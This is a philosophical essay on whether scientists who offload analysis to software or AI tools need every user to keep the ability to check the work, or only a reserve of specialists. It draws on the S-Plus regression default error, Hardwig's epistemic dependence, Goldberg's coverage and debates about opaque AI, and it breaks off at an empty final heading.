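# Who must still be able to do the work when scientists hand it to a tool: every user, or a few specialists?

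## What has to survive when a task is handed to a tool

Offloading means handing a mental task to something outside the head, such as a written list, a calculator, a statistics package or an AI system. Scientists do it all the time, usually because the tool is faster and makes fewer mistakes than they would. But when the tool is wrong, somebody has to notice. People disagree about how many members of a field must still be able to do that, and how much each of them must know.

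Linear regression is an everyday case. An ecologist has counted the fish in 200 lakes and measured each lake's pollution, temperature and altitude. She wants to know how the number of fish changes with pollution when the other two stay the same. She types one line into a statistics package, and the package returns an estimate for each variable. These estimates make the sum of the squared gaps between the predicted and the counted fish as small as possible. In matrix form they are

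β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where y is the column of fish counts and X is the table of measurements, with a row for each lake and a column for each variable. The step marked ⁻¹, inverting a matrix, is tedious by hand with four columns and hopeless with forty. The ecologist may have learned it once. She could not do it now, and she has plenty of company: Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, take up the objection that few researchers compute by hand what their statistical software computes, and that science has absorbed the loss.

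### The four parts of fallback competence

Fallback competence is the ability to notice a tool's error, find its cause, do the task without the tool, or teach others to do these things. Each of these abilities can exist without the others, which is easiest to see if something goes wrong with the lakes.

Suppose the ecologist re-enters altitude in metres instead of kilometres, and the estimate for pollution changes. That is an error, because changing the units of one variable in a regression affects only that variable's coefficient. She can notice the error without any matrix algebra if she knows this fact and is in the habit of testing it.

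Diagnosing the fault takes more knowledge. High lakes are cold, so altitude and temperature carry almost the same information. This makes XᵀX very close to a matrix with no inverse, and the package's rounding errors, normally too small to matter, grow large enough to change the printed digits. A colleague in statistics might work this out in an hour. Redoing the work means getting sound estimates without the faulty routine, for instance by programming the least-squares calculation in a more stable form. Teaching means showing next year's students the trick with the units and explaining why it works.

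Such trouble was once common. Longley (1967) tested least-squares programs on routine problems with economic data, and for most of the programs he had to alter either the data or the program to get numerically accurate answers. He thought it essential to understand the basic arithmetic and its effect on the results.

Four different people could hold the four parts. Noticing is often separate from the other three, because much of it is tacit. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how experienced researchers sense that a curve has the wrong shape, or that a result is suspiciously tidy, without being able to explain completely what gave it away. Such researchers may teach badly. Other people could redo the whole calculation but never look at the output closely enough to find a reason to.

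In a real case from 2002, a single group at Johns Hopkins University supplied all four parts. The group was studying whether deaths rise on days with more particles in the air. It used a function in the S-Plus statistics package that fits a regression in which the effects of season and temperature follow smooth curves. Because this type of regression has no exact one-step solution, the function improves its estimate in rounds and stops when another round changes little. Its default settings let it stop too early for this kind of data. Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002) report in *New Problems for an Old Design* that they noticed the fault while exploring how sensitive their results were to the details of the model.

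To diagnose the problem, Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, simulated 1,000 series of daily deaths in which the true effect was a 0.51% rise in deaths for every 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. The default settings overestimated this effect by 36% on average, and stricter settings by 7%. They then redid the analysis of the 90 largest American cities. The estimated rise in deaths fell from 0.41% to 0.27% with stricter settings, and to 0.21% with a different kind of regression. The teaching consisted of a published table of better settings and advice from Samet and colleagues that researchers explore how much their findings depend on the choice of model.

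The people who caught the fault were heavy users of the function, and most were also professional biostatisticians, so the case doesn't show whether every user needs these abilities or only a few specialists do.

### Depending on work that one cannot check

When the ecologist believes her estimates, she relies on programmers and numerical analysts whose work she has never seen. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means having good reason to believe something because someone else has the evidence for it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such belief can be rational, provided the chain of appeals to authority ends with someone who has the evidence.

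In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, Wagenknecht (2014) called a scientist's dependence on a colleague opaque when she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work or assess it in any depth. The dependence is translucent if she has that expertise but relies on the colleague anyway. Wagenknecht acknowledged that many working relationships fall between the two.

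A colleague's work is "translucent" rather than "transparent" because even an expert can check it only in part. As Jebeile (2018) explains in *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity*, she can inspect his results but has to assume that he performed the experiment correctly, since the results themselves could mislead her. Jebeile's example is the Herschel space observatory, whose raw measurements passed through several centres on the ground, each of which corrected and simplified them before other scientists used them. No one person had the expertise for every step. If a team could not assess the data it received, an error in them would carry through to the next stage and the finished image.

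Wagenknecht meant her terms for dependence on colleagues, but they also apply to dependence on a tool, as long as there are people behind it. The ecologist's dependence on her package is opaque for matrix inversion, but slightly less than opaque overall, because she can still change the units and see what happens.

The reserve for a task is the group of people in a community who keep fallback competence for it. Each task has its own reserve, so ecology may have hundreds of people who can identify a fish without a database and three who can repair the regression software. A reserve can also be uneven across the four parts, with many people who could notice an error and almost nobody who could redo the work. Its members don't have to belong to the field in a narrow sense. The ecologists' reserve for matrix inversion may consist largely of statisticians, in which case the ecologists have to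 be able to reach them.

### The two views, and the ground between them

On the community view, offloading is safe if a reserve of people who can still do the work exists somewhere in the community. One argument for this view is that no scientist can keep up the skill behind every tool she uses, and the ecologist has less time for the lakes if she spends hours on matrix algebra. Another is that some errors require deep skill more than widespread skill. The person who can trace a rounding fault has probably worked on such things for years, and a thousand people who half-remember an algebra course could not replace her. A third is that everybody uses the same tool, so one repair serves everybody. By the time Samet and colleagues wrote, a new version of S-Plus already had revised default settings, so a user who had never heard of the problem could get the better settings by upgrading.

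*Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge* (de Ridder, 2014) makes the more ambitious argument that scientific knowledge is collective because its justification requires a group of mutually dependent scientists. If de Ridder is right, it is a mistake to ask whether each user could justify the result on her own, because no single person could.

The community view is more demanding than it may sound. Heidari and Mohseni, who write about AI, would allow a task to pass to a machine only if the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the results, and will keep the skills to do so. When people stopped doing a task in the past, they observe, the understanding usually moved to specialists, toolmakers and teachers. AI can take over a task without any human holding the understanding that it displaces. They also take from the philosopher Kenneth Boyd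 the warning that a group's understanding becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything. A good track record for the tool therefore does not satisfy the view in this form. There have to be actual people. (Some philosophers reject even that much: Heidari and Mohseni mention Ortmann, for whom established reliability is all that reliance on AI requires.)

On the every-user view, offloading is safe only if each user keeps some ability to check the work, though the ecologist need not know how to invert matrices by hand. The best argument for this view, which counts against my ecologist, is about where errors occur.

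Dominici and colleagues traced the bias from the S-Plus default to analyses in which the effects were small and the model contained at least two smooth curves. A specialist who examines a package in general may miss a fault that appears only with certain kinds of data, and it is the user who sees the data.

Pagano (2002), in *Computers don't make mistakes, people do*, drew that lesson for a mailing list of users of a different package, Stata. He wrote that the mistake had taken five years to discover and arose because researchers accepted a default value "without investigating its effects". Heidari and Mohseni also give the every-user view some support, although their test applies to the community rather than to each user. They argue that researchers can verify only methods they understand, and that someone who cannot program cannot faithfully check a simulation, however plausible an AI makes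 it sound.

Recent guidance on AI in research also favors making users responsible for checking a tool's output. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) recommends that whoever deploys an AI tool take full responsibility for verifying its output and not delegate that responsibility. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (2025) asks researchers to validate what AI systems produce and to stay able to explain and defend their conclusions. Such advice reflects a fear, stated openly in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), of a generation that can operate the tools of science but lacks the logic to question them. These are recommendations and worries, not measurements of how much checking ability a user needs before it does any good.

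Several positions lie in between. One could require every user to know enough to notice an odd result, and a few specialists to know enough to diagnose it and redo the work. One could also require each laboratory to have somebody who understands the method. The policy guide for research groups comes close to this when it asks that critical scientific knowledge grow within the group and not be outsourced to a tool. Heidari and Mohseni say that early-career researchers should carry out their methods without AI until they are competent, and may rely on it more as their competence grows. That leaves open how much of a skill remains after twenty years without use.

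### A field of 1,000 users

We can compare these positions by imagining a field of 1,000 scientists who all use the same analysis tool. Each scientist runs it on their own data, publishes the results and reads some of what the others publish. The tool is nearly always right, but it has one fault that shifts the estimates for certain kinds of data without stopping the program or printing a warning. Every year some of the scientists retire, and newcomers who have never worked without the tool replace them.

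Suppose that ten of the 1,000 have all four parts of fallback competence and the other 990 have none. The field may be safe on the community view, but on the every-user view it is unsafe until the 990 can do some checking of their own. Someone who wants every user to have a little competence and a few to have a lot would leave the ten as they are and teach the rest to notice faults. Ten is only an illustration, and how few specialists would be enough depends on how likely each one is to encounter the fault and act on it.

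Counting the people who are able to check a result shows whether someone could check it, but not whether anyone will. A capable person has to come across the affected results, have the time and a reason to look into them, take her own doubt seriously, and tell the others. In *The Competence Crisis* (2026), a piece of design fiction about research in software engineering, errors spread when researchers are "unable or unwilling" to question what they work with. Fiction isn't evidence that this happens, but inability and unwillingness are different problems, and training addresses only the first.

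*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts by researchers, most of them at American universities, of one occasion when they had used an AI tool for programming. Each researcher explained how they had decided that the output was acceptable. They mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in 3%, and review by another person in 2%. The checks they reported varied little with their programming experience.

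The percentages count only what people mentioned about a single remembered episode, and some respondents surely did more than they wrote down. O'Brien and colleagues also treated a phrase such as "I tested the suggestion" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant a set of formal tests. An experienced programmer who "ran the code" may also have noticed much more in the result than a beginner would, and a count of strategies would not show that.

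Still, running the code is a weak check for the kind of fault the 1,000 scientists face, because the faulty program runs and prints a plausible number. In the survey, less experienced programmers rated the tool's ability to do the task above their own, while experienced ones rated their own ability higher. So a newcomer to the field might well see an estimate that looks wrong, conclude that the mistake must be hers, and say nothing to the ten people who could have told her otherwise.

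## Why scientists may rely on checks made by others

In the imagined field, 990 users who cannot check their tool publish results from it every year. On the community view, they are entitled to do so as long as the field still has its ten specialists. Philosophers first made this argument about scientists who depend on colleagues, and it was applied to machines only later.

### Knowing without the evidence

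Hardwig started from the many things he believed without having any evidence for them, for instance that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine how to get the evidence for any one of them, but he could not get it for all of them, because life is short and most of the evidence takes years of training to reach.

Suppose that A has investigated a claim, p, and has good evidence for it. B has no such evidence, but has good reason to think that A does. Hardwig argued that B then has a good reason to believe p, though a strange one, because it adds nothing to the case for p. If a third person, C, has evidence against p, only A's reasons, not B's, matter in the dispute.

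On this account, B's belief is rational even if B could not follow A's evidence. Otherwise most of what anyone believes in a complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational the more their culture found out. Hardwig also thought that someone who insisted on judging everything for herself would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. A layperson can raise an objection that may be devastating, but only someone with A's competence can tell whether it is. Similarly, the ecologist who sees her estimate move when she changes the units can report the change, but she needs a statistician to say what it means.

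Experts, too, are laypeople for much of their own work. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how long charmed particles survive before they decay. One of the authors, William Bugg, described the work to him. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then examined 2.5 million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 among them that involved charmed particles. One of these groups spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data.

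Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. All of them were experimenters, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and built the equipment.

Hardwig reduced cases of this sort to a chain of five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true, so is o.
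- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and that if n and o are both true, so is p.
- E knows that D knows p.

Nobody here has all the evidence for p. Hardwig thought we must still say somebody knows it, unless we are willing to say that most research never produces knowledge. Perhaps D and E know p, in which case a person can know something without having the evidence and maybe without fully understanding it. Or perhaps only the group knows p, and D should say "we know" instead of "I know". Hardwig left the choice to his readers, though he found the group answer perhaps easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have evidence for it.

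Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, defends a version of the group answer with a story about two newspaper readers in different possible worlds. In November 1919, Jekyll and Hyde each read, and believe, that observations of an eclipse have confirmed Einstein's theory of gravity. In Jekyll's world, Arthur Eddington's team did the work properly. In Hyde's, Eddington threw out eighteen photographic plates for no good scientific reason, and with those plates the results would have favoured Newton. (Miller thinks Hyde's version is what really happened, though historians disagree.) Both readers hold the same true belief on the same evidence, but Miller argues that only Jekyll has knowledge, and that the difference lies in the evidence other people have.

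The same could happen with software. Imagine two fields whose users see identical output, but specialists have tested the tool thoroughly in only the first field, because those in the second retired before doing so. If Miller is right, the users in the second field don't know their results even when the results are true, and they couldn't tell this from what they see on their screens.

This reliance depends heavily on the specialists' character. Koskinen (2023) reports in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that in 1991 Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". In his earlier paper, Hardwig had already noted that doubts about an expert's motives matter much more to a layperson than to another expert. Experts will discover that a colleague is biased or dishonest by testing the colleague's arguments,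 but a layperson has to judge the person because she cannot judge the arguments.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, replies that scientists do not need to trust each other. He defines trusting a colleague's report as assuming that she has good reasons for it, and relying on it as assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies in this way on hitters who miss more often than they hit. This reliance is justified if the manager chose them based on real evidence of their ability and intentions. Machery quotes a senior scientist who felt her deepest beliefs about research had been shaken when she discovered that a member of her laboratory had invented his data. He argues that she could carry on by relying on her collaborators without trusting them.

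Machery may be right that science would survive the change, but reliance gives a user less than trust does. In another of his examples, a lost hiker follows a stranger's uncertain directions and then asks the next person she meets. If a field has only one specialist, the user has no one else to ask, and no one could tell if that specialist became careless. Hardwig worried less about bias among peers because they could find each other out.

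### "I would have heard about it by now"

Hardwig's B knows that A has looked into the matter, but most users of a statistics package have never heard of the people who test it. They keep using it because nobody has told them that anything is wrong.

Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in his book *Relying on Others* (2010) and called it coverage. A person rejects a claim because "if p were true one would have heard about it by now" (quoted in Gerken 2012, *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*). *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it, because the newspapers would have reported it. The paper sets out five conditions that Goldberg says such a belief must meet to count as knowledge. All five apply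 to beliefs about a fault in the tool that the 1,000 scientists use.

| Condition | What it means for the tool | What happens as the ten specialists leave |
|---|---|---|
| A source exists | Somebody tends to report faults in the tool | Holds until the last one goes |
| The source is reliable | The specialists usually find such faults and publish them | Weakens, first for unusual kinds of data |
| Enough time has passed | The fault has been there for as long as they need to find and report it | They need longer, and users may not realise it |
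| The news would reach me | The user reads the journal or mailing list that would carry a warning | Changes little |
| I have heard nothing | No warning has reached the user | Becomes easier to meet |

The condition about time is likely to fail first. Suppose each specialist, working independently, has a one-in-five chance per year of meeting the fault, recognising it and publishing a warning. The chance of a warning within two years is then 99% with ten specialists, 74% with three and 36% with one. Even a lone specialist has an 89% chance of publishing a warning within ten years, so the field still has a fairly reliable source over a long enough period. But a user who learned to trust a tool after two years without a warning, when there were more specialists, will now trust it much too soon.

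How much the user can infer from the silence depends on the number of specialists. Suppose the tool had a 10% chance of containing such a fault when it came out. After two years without a warning, the chance is about 0.1% if there are ten specialists, 3% if there are three, and nearly 7% if there is one. With no specialists, it is still 10%, although she has heard no warning in that case either.

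I made these numbers up, and the assumption that the specialists work independently is optimistic. Ten people who had the same teacher and study the same kind of data may all miss an error for the same reason, in which case they are little better than one person at catching it. A large reserve of specialists can also be slow to find errors. According to Pagano, the mistake with the S-Plus settings took five years to discover, in a field with many professional biostatisticians. A user who assumed in the third year that she would already have heard of any such mistake would have been wrong.

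Goldberg distinguishes knowledge from justified belief. For a user to know from silence that the tool is sound, the conditions must actually hold. To be justified in believing it, she must be sensitive to whether her community makes it likely that they hold. She can therefore be justified but mistaken if a normally dependable source fails her once. But a user who has no idea whether anyone still tests the tool is hardly sensitive to this. So even on this version of the community view, every user should have some notion of who checks the tool, though she need not be able to check it herself.

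Coverage can also fail when many people know about a problem. In another case from *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, Jim, a white worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping black drivers for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press* if it were true. It is true, and many of the city's residents know it, but the newspaper has not reported it. A research field might likewise fail to report the odd results a student keeps getting, if the specialists assume that students make mistakes.

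Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends the idea of coverage from news to objections. Suppose someone posts a video claiming that an accepted scientific result is wrong. Levy thinks a layperson may sometimes ignore it on the grounds that experts would already have dealt with the objection if it were any good. This works only if experts take up objections that deserve an answer and change their minds when an objection is right, and if news of the change reaches the layperson. Levy is responding to Hrishikesh Joshi, who argued that experts must be seen to answer even poor objections. Levy points out that someone who cannot tell a good objection from a bad one cannot tell a good answer from a bad one either.

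Levy admits that this reasoning fails for obscure subjects. If a video dated the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini to about 2500 BCE, some nine centuries before the accepted date, he could not dismiss it this way, because he could not expect newspapers to report that experts had changed their minds. The stopping rule inside a statistical function is at least as obscure. Research fields therefore need their own channels for such news, and users have to read them.

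Levy also finds an early statement of something close to the community view in John Stuart Mill, who attributed it to an opponent: "it is enough if there is always somebody capable of answering them". Mill wanted the public to hear objections for themselves, and Levy answers that coverage does not involve hiding objections from anyone. He concedes, though, that a person who dismisses a bad objection to good science may, like Jekyll and Hyde, be unable to tell herself apart from one who dismisses a good objection to bad science.

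### When nobody understands the instrument

So far there has always been a person at the end of the chain. Koskinen argues that with some AI systems there isn't.

The philosophers who stress trust between scientists have written little about instruments, so Koskinen reconstructs the rule that they seem to accept. A scientist may rely on an instrument that she doesn't understand, provided that somebody does understand it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. We rely on bridges in the same way, trusting their engineers. Koskinen follows the philosopher Annette Baier in holding that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. A thing can't betray anyone, so we can only rely on it. Responsibility matters partly because designers make value judgements. Whoever builds a program to find tumours in scans, for example, must decide whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, and users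 have to assume that the decision was reasonable.

Koskinen takes the next step from Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations in 2004 and 2009. A process is opaque to people who do not know everything epistemically relevant about it, which is roughly everything that bears on whether to believe its result. Usually they could learn it, but Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to them if, given their nature, they could not. He thought that the simulations of his day were already too fast and complex for any person or group to follow or reproduce. Koskinen says the same of many systems that learn from data, including those that sort images, which are black boxes even to their own developers.

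Boge calls a process essentially opaque when a particular person cannot know all its relevant elements, and fundamentally opaque when no one can. A reserve of specialists can make up for the limits of a particular user, but not for limits that all humans share.

Koskinen describes a 2018 experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small round patch that looks to a person like a jumble of bright colours. When they photographed it in a scene, image classifiers reported a toaster, whatever else was in the picture and whatever the camera angle. The reason the patch works is still not entirely clear. Scientists would probably notice if their classifier took a seagull for a toaster, but they could miss a subtler mistake. Of the four parts of fallback competence, diagnosing therefore suffers most. People can still notice an absurd output, and somebody may be able to sort the pictures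 by eye.

The argument may rule out too much, because "all of the relevant elements" is a very high standard. Nobody could follow every multiplication a computer performs when it inverts a matrix with 10,000 columns. We still let a numerical analyst take responsibility for the result, because she understands the method and knows why steps of that kind are correct. Either the single multiplications are not relevant elements, or scientists have been breaking Koskinen's rule for decades. Her argument is more convincing for a trained network, where the developers understand how they trained it but may not know which features of the data it uses. *Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to Koskinen, argues that developers can be responsible even for the processing of opaque systems, and points out that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in research done entirely by humans.

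Koskinen had considered a similar comparison with the human mind. Scientists cannot see how their own memories and hunches work. They may have hunches, but they may not offer them as justification. They have to give public reasons that others can examine, and those reasons need not match how they arrived at the idea. When a claim rests on the output of an opaque classifier, there may be no reasons to give apart from that output. She accepts that opacity does no harm if the system only suggests a hypothesis and people then test it without such systems. Her objection therefore does not apply to a good deal of AI use, as long as somebody can still do the testing.

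Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that scientists may trust the results of an opaque simulation, one that nobody can follow, if it is a reliable process. They call this view computational reliabilism and name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes what many scientists do, but objects that it leaves out who is responsible. A more practical question is whether these four sources could exist in a field with no reserve of people who can still do the work.

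Verification means checking whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking whether its results match the world. Both require correct answers from a source other than the program. For example, a biologist can compare a predicted protein structure with one that a laboratory has determined by experiment. The experimenters don't need to know anything about neural networks, but they do need to know how to determine a structure. If laboratories gave up that skill because prediction was cheaper, they would stop producing new structures, and nobody could check predictions for proteins unlike those already studied.

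Robustness analysis means changing the settings or assumptions to see whether the result holds. A computer can try a thousand variations overnight, but someone still has to know which ones should leave the result unchanged. The ecologist's check with metres and kilometres worked only because she knew what a change of units should do. Samet and colleagues found the S-Plus fault by exploring their model in much the same way.

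The history of past uses is the least dependable of the four by itself, because a failure enters the record only if someone notices it. If a field can no longer notice failures, apparent successes will accumulate and the tool will seem safer every year. Expert knowledge depends on there being people who have it, and those people are the reserve.

So all four sources of reliability depend on people who have kept some competence. Durán and Formanek should accept this, since they require, in a passage Koskinen quotes, that the sources themselves be reliable. People can have much of this competence without understanding how the tool works. For example, those who determine protein structures can catch an error in a prediction without being able to say why the network made it.

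Protein structures are also the favourite example of those who think that what worries Koskinen is not new. In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) presents AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts these structures, as a counterexample to Koskinen's view that relying on an opaque system requires trusting someone who understands it. Duede agrees that scientists can have good evidence that such systems are reliable, but argues that the principles that entitle them to rely on AI are philosophically new.

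*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) examines the same case through three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established principles, and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and gives up the third, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, for whom scientific knowledge is not a matter of what individuals know. Hardwig liked the idea of group knowledge because it kept understanding and evidence with the knower, even if the knower was a group. That advantage is lost if group knowledge can include predictions whose basis no member understands.

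### What a community has to keep

Heidari and Mohseni, writing in October 2026, assume that AI is more accurate than human researchers at the core tasks of science, so their case doesn't depend on its errors. They argue that people must still understand the results. Their test for handing over a task is whether the community can still understand and contest the results, and whether accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

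Both parts apply to the community, and Heidari and Mohseni say that no member has to understand everything. This turns Hardwig's conclusion into a policy. They add that understanding must be spread across human members and passed on to new ones, so a single professor without students would not be enough. But they do not say how many people must understand. They treat understanding as a matter of degree and ask whether a practice moves the community towards it or away from it. By that measure, a fall from ten specialists to three or from three to two is a loss, but the measure does not set a point at which a field should stop using the tool.

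Heidari and Mohseni argue that scientists may depend on a human expert because others can question her and hold her to account. They add that when scientists gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other such experts. Earlier tools also took over single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can take over the whole cycle, including the checking. They illustrate the older pattern with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that went through more cases than any person could survey. Mathematicians argued about whether this was a proof, but came to accept it, partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program.

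This shows how some AI differs from older tools, but not that the older losses were harmless. Heidari and Mohseni make the historical claim that understanding "usually" passed to other humans, but they support it with little besides the theorem. The S-Plus case also suggests that it isn't enough for some people in a community to understand a tool, because they must also check the results that depend on it. Some people could understand the function, but biased estimates still went into print for years because nobody with the right knowledge had looked at the affected results.

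Boyd warns that group understanding is empty if no member needs to grasp anything. This is plainly correct about a field in which nobody understands anything, but its implications for a field with one gap are less clear. If an AI system that reports o whenever it receives m replaced C in Hardwig's chain, no human would grasp why m leads to o, but A, B and D would understand as much as before. The group's understanding would be incomplete but not empty. To object to the gap, Heidari and Mohseni need their further premise that understanding is one of the aims of science in its own right. Someone who cares only about catching errors will ask instead whether people can test o in some other way.

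Heidari and Mohseni would let scientists rely on findings that are verified but not understood, provided they disclose this. They call a finding verified if it has passed checks that the community accepts, and understood only if members can also explain, defend and contest it. Their example is the large set of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computer can confirm a proof that no mathematician grasps. Heidari and Mohseni want scientists to disclose this both when they publish such a result and when they rely on it in later arguments. They would first try to explain the findings whose failure would do serious harm and those on which many others depend. They compare relying on unexplained findings to the use of general anaesthesia, which doctors gave for more than a century without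 a full account of how it works.

Heidari and Mohseni note that a formal check shows that the formal statement follows, given the formalisation and a trustworthy checker. A few specialists must still be able to tell whether that statement is the theorem the mathematicians had in mind.

Heidari and Mohseni also consider the objection that AI systems might belong to the community if they can explain and criticise scientific claims, in which case the ten specialists could all be software. They answer that the understanding in question is human understanding, because science serves human ends, and that whatever a machine understands but cannot convey to people does not add to it. They also observe that today's systems are not bound by professional norms and have no reputation at stake in what they claim, but they do not rule out that future systems might qualify as members.

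Heidari and Mohseni's reply about human understanding follows from how they define the aim of science, so it will persuade only those who share that aim. Another of their reasons matters more for the narrower purpose of catching errors. Confirming that a system is accurate in a new domain requires a check that does not rely wholly on that system. This alone does not show that the check has to be human. A second AI system might be enough if its mistakes were different enough from those of the first, which researchers can measure. Heidari and Mohseni want the check to be independent of AI altogether as long as nobody can confirm the reliability and aims of AI systems without using AI. They accept that this reason would matter less if someone solved that problem and could prove it.

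Their argument allows a machine to help maintain the reserve, and they say that people can gain real understanding with the help of AI. A system would enlarge the reserve, without being part of it, if it taught some of the 990 users to diagnose a fault without its help.

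## What each user may still need to be able to do

Ten specialists can't help the ecologist if she never contacts them. The view that every user must still be able to do the work starts from this problem. Three separate arguments support it, though none requires her to invert a matrix by hand. They concern noticing errors, choosing whom to believe, and taking responsibility for what one publishes.

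### Someone has to call the specialists

A statistician could trace the rounding fault in an hour, but she won't start until somebody tells her that the numbers look odd. The ecologist is the person most likely to notice, because she has the estimates in front of her and knows roughly how many fish a lake can hold. If she doesn't notice, she will publish the estimates and no specialist will look for the fault.

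The best reply is that only one user has to notice and report a fault in a shared tool. Suppose each of the 990 ordinary users has a 0.5% chance per year of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within the year is 1 − 0.995⁹⁹⁰, or about 99%. A field could apparently tolerate many inattentive users.

But the fault in the imagined field affects only certain kinds of data. If 20 of the users have such data, the chance that someone notices the fault falls to about 10% a year. Some errors affect only one person. The ecologist may have fitted a straight line where the number of fish rises with temperature and then drops, and the package will fit it without a warning. No other user has her data, so her own 0.5% chance of noticing the error is nearly all the protection she has, apart from a sharp co-author or referee. These figures are invented, but whatever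 the real ones are, each user's ability to notice an error matters more when fewer people encounter it.

### When a tool and a colleague disagree

Suppose the package estimates that a lake loses forty fish for each extra unit of pollution. A colleague who has studied these lakes for thirty years thinks the true number is closer to ten. The ecologist can't assess the matrix algebra, and she knows the lakes less well than he does.

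Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman thought that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons of her own for thinking that one expert's are better. He listed five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
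- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including formal qualifications
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Goldman had people in mind, and the list looks different when one of the "experts" is a tool.

Unlike a statistics package, which gives no arguments, a chatbot gives as many as the user likes, but they are hard to use as evidence. Goldman conceded that a novice can seldom judge an expert's premises. She might still notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. But he warned that quick, smooth replies may show only practice in debating. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack debating skill. A chatbot answers objections quickly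 and smoothly whether or not it is right, so its replies are close to worthless as evidence.

Agreement is worth something only if the second opinion could have come out differently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes: a thousand of them add nothing to his word. The same holds for software. If a second package prints the same estimate as the first, the odds that the estimate is right go up by the factor

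P(second prints it | first printed it and it is right) / P(second prints it | first printed it and it is wrong)

Many packages call the same underlying library for matrix arithmetic. Two such packages will print the same number whether or not the library is correct, so an ecologist who compares them learns nothing about that step. If someone wrote the second program independently, and it would repeat the first one's mistake only 5% of the time, agreement multiplies the odds that the result is right by about 20. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that dependent agreement is not always worthless, and he may be right about people, who can have good reasons for choosing whom to follow. A program that passes on a library's output did not choose that library, though its developers did.

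The ecologist can still use third-party appraisals of the tool, in the form of published tests. These are only as good as the specialists who carry them out, so the ecologist still depends on a few people who can do the work. Interests matter less directly. A package has no interests that could bias its estimates, but the company that sells it may gain from a flattering test. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

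Goldman thought that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence about the expert. Novices who can't answer a question themselves can check the expert's answer later, if the question has become easy by then. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell.

A regression estimate can't be checked this way, because nobody will ever observe the true effect of pollution on the lakes. But the ecologist can invent a case where she knows the answer. She keeps her real measurements of pollution, temperature and altitude, makes up fish counts in which each unit of pollution reduces the count by exactly ten fish, adds some random variation, and runs the package. Over a few hundred rounds, the estimated reduction should average close to ten. Because she uses her own measurements, the test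 covers the kind of data she actually has, which a specialist's general test might not. She can use it to find out whether the package is to blame for the disagreement with her colleague, though not whether her colleague is right about the lakes.

Levy doubts that novices can use Goldman's sources of evidence as Goldman hoped. To tell whether experts agree independently, for example, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other, which takes expertise. Levy thinks this evidence helps people extend trust they already have to new sources, but does little for someone who has no idea whom to trust. The problem is serious when the ecologist uses the second package, because she may not know which library it calls. It is less serious when she uses the invented fish, because she put the answer in herself.

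A defender of the community view can reply that she should ask a statistician rather than settle such disputes herself. Levy himself would rather promote well-placed trust than train novices as judges. That is good advice when she has a statistician to ask, but even then she has to recognise that there is a dispute, and people often get an estimate from a package with no experienced colleague around to contradict it.

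### What an author answers for

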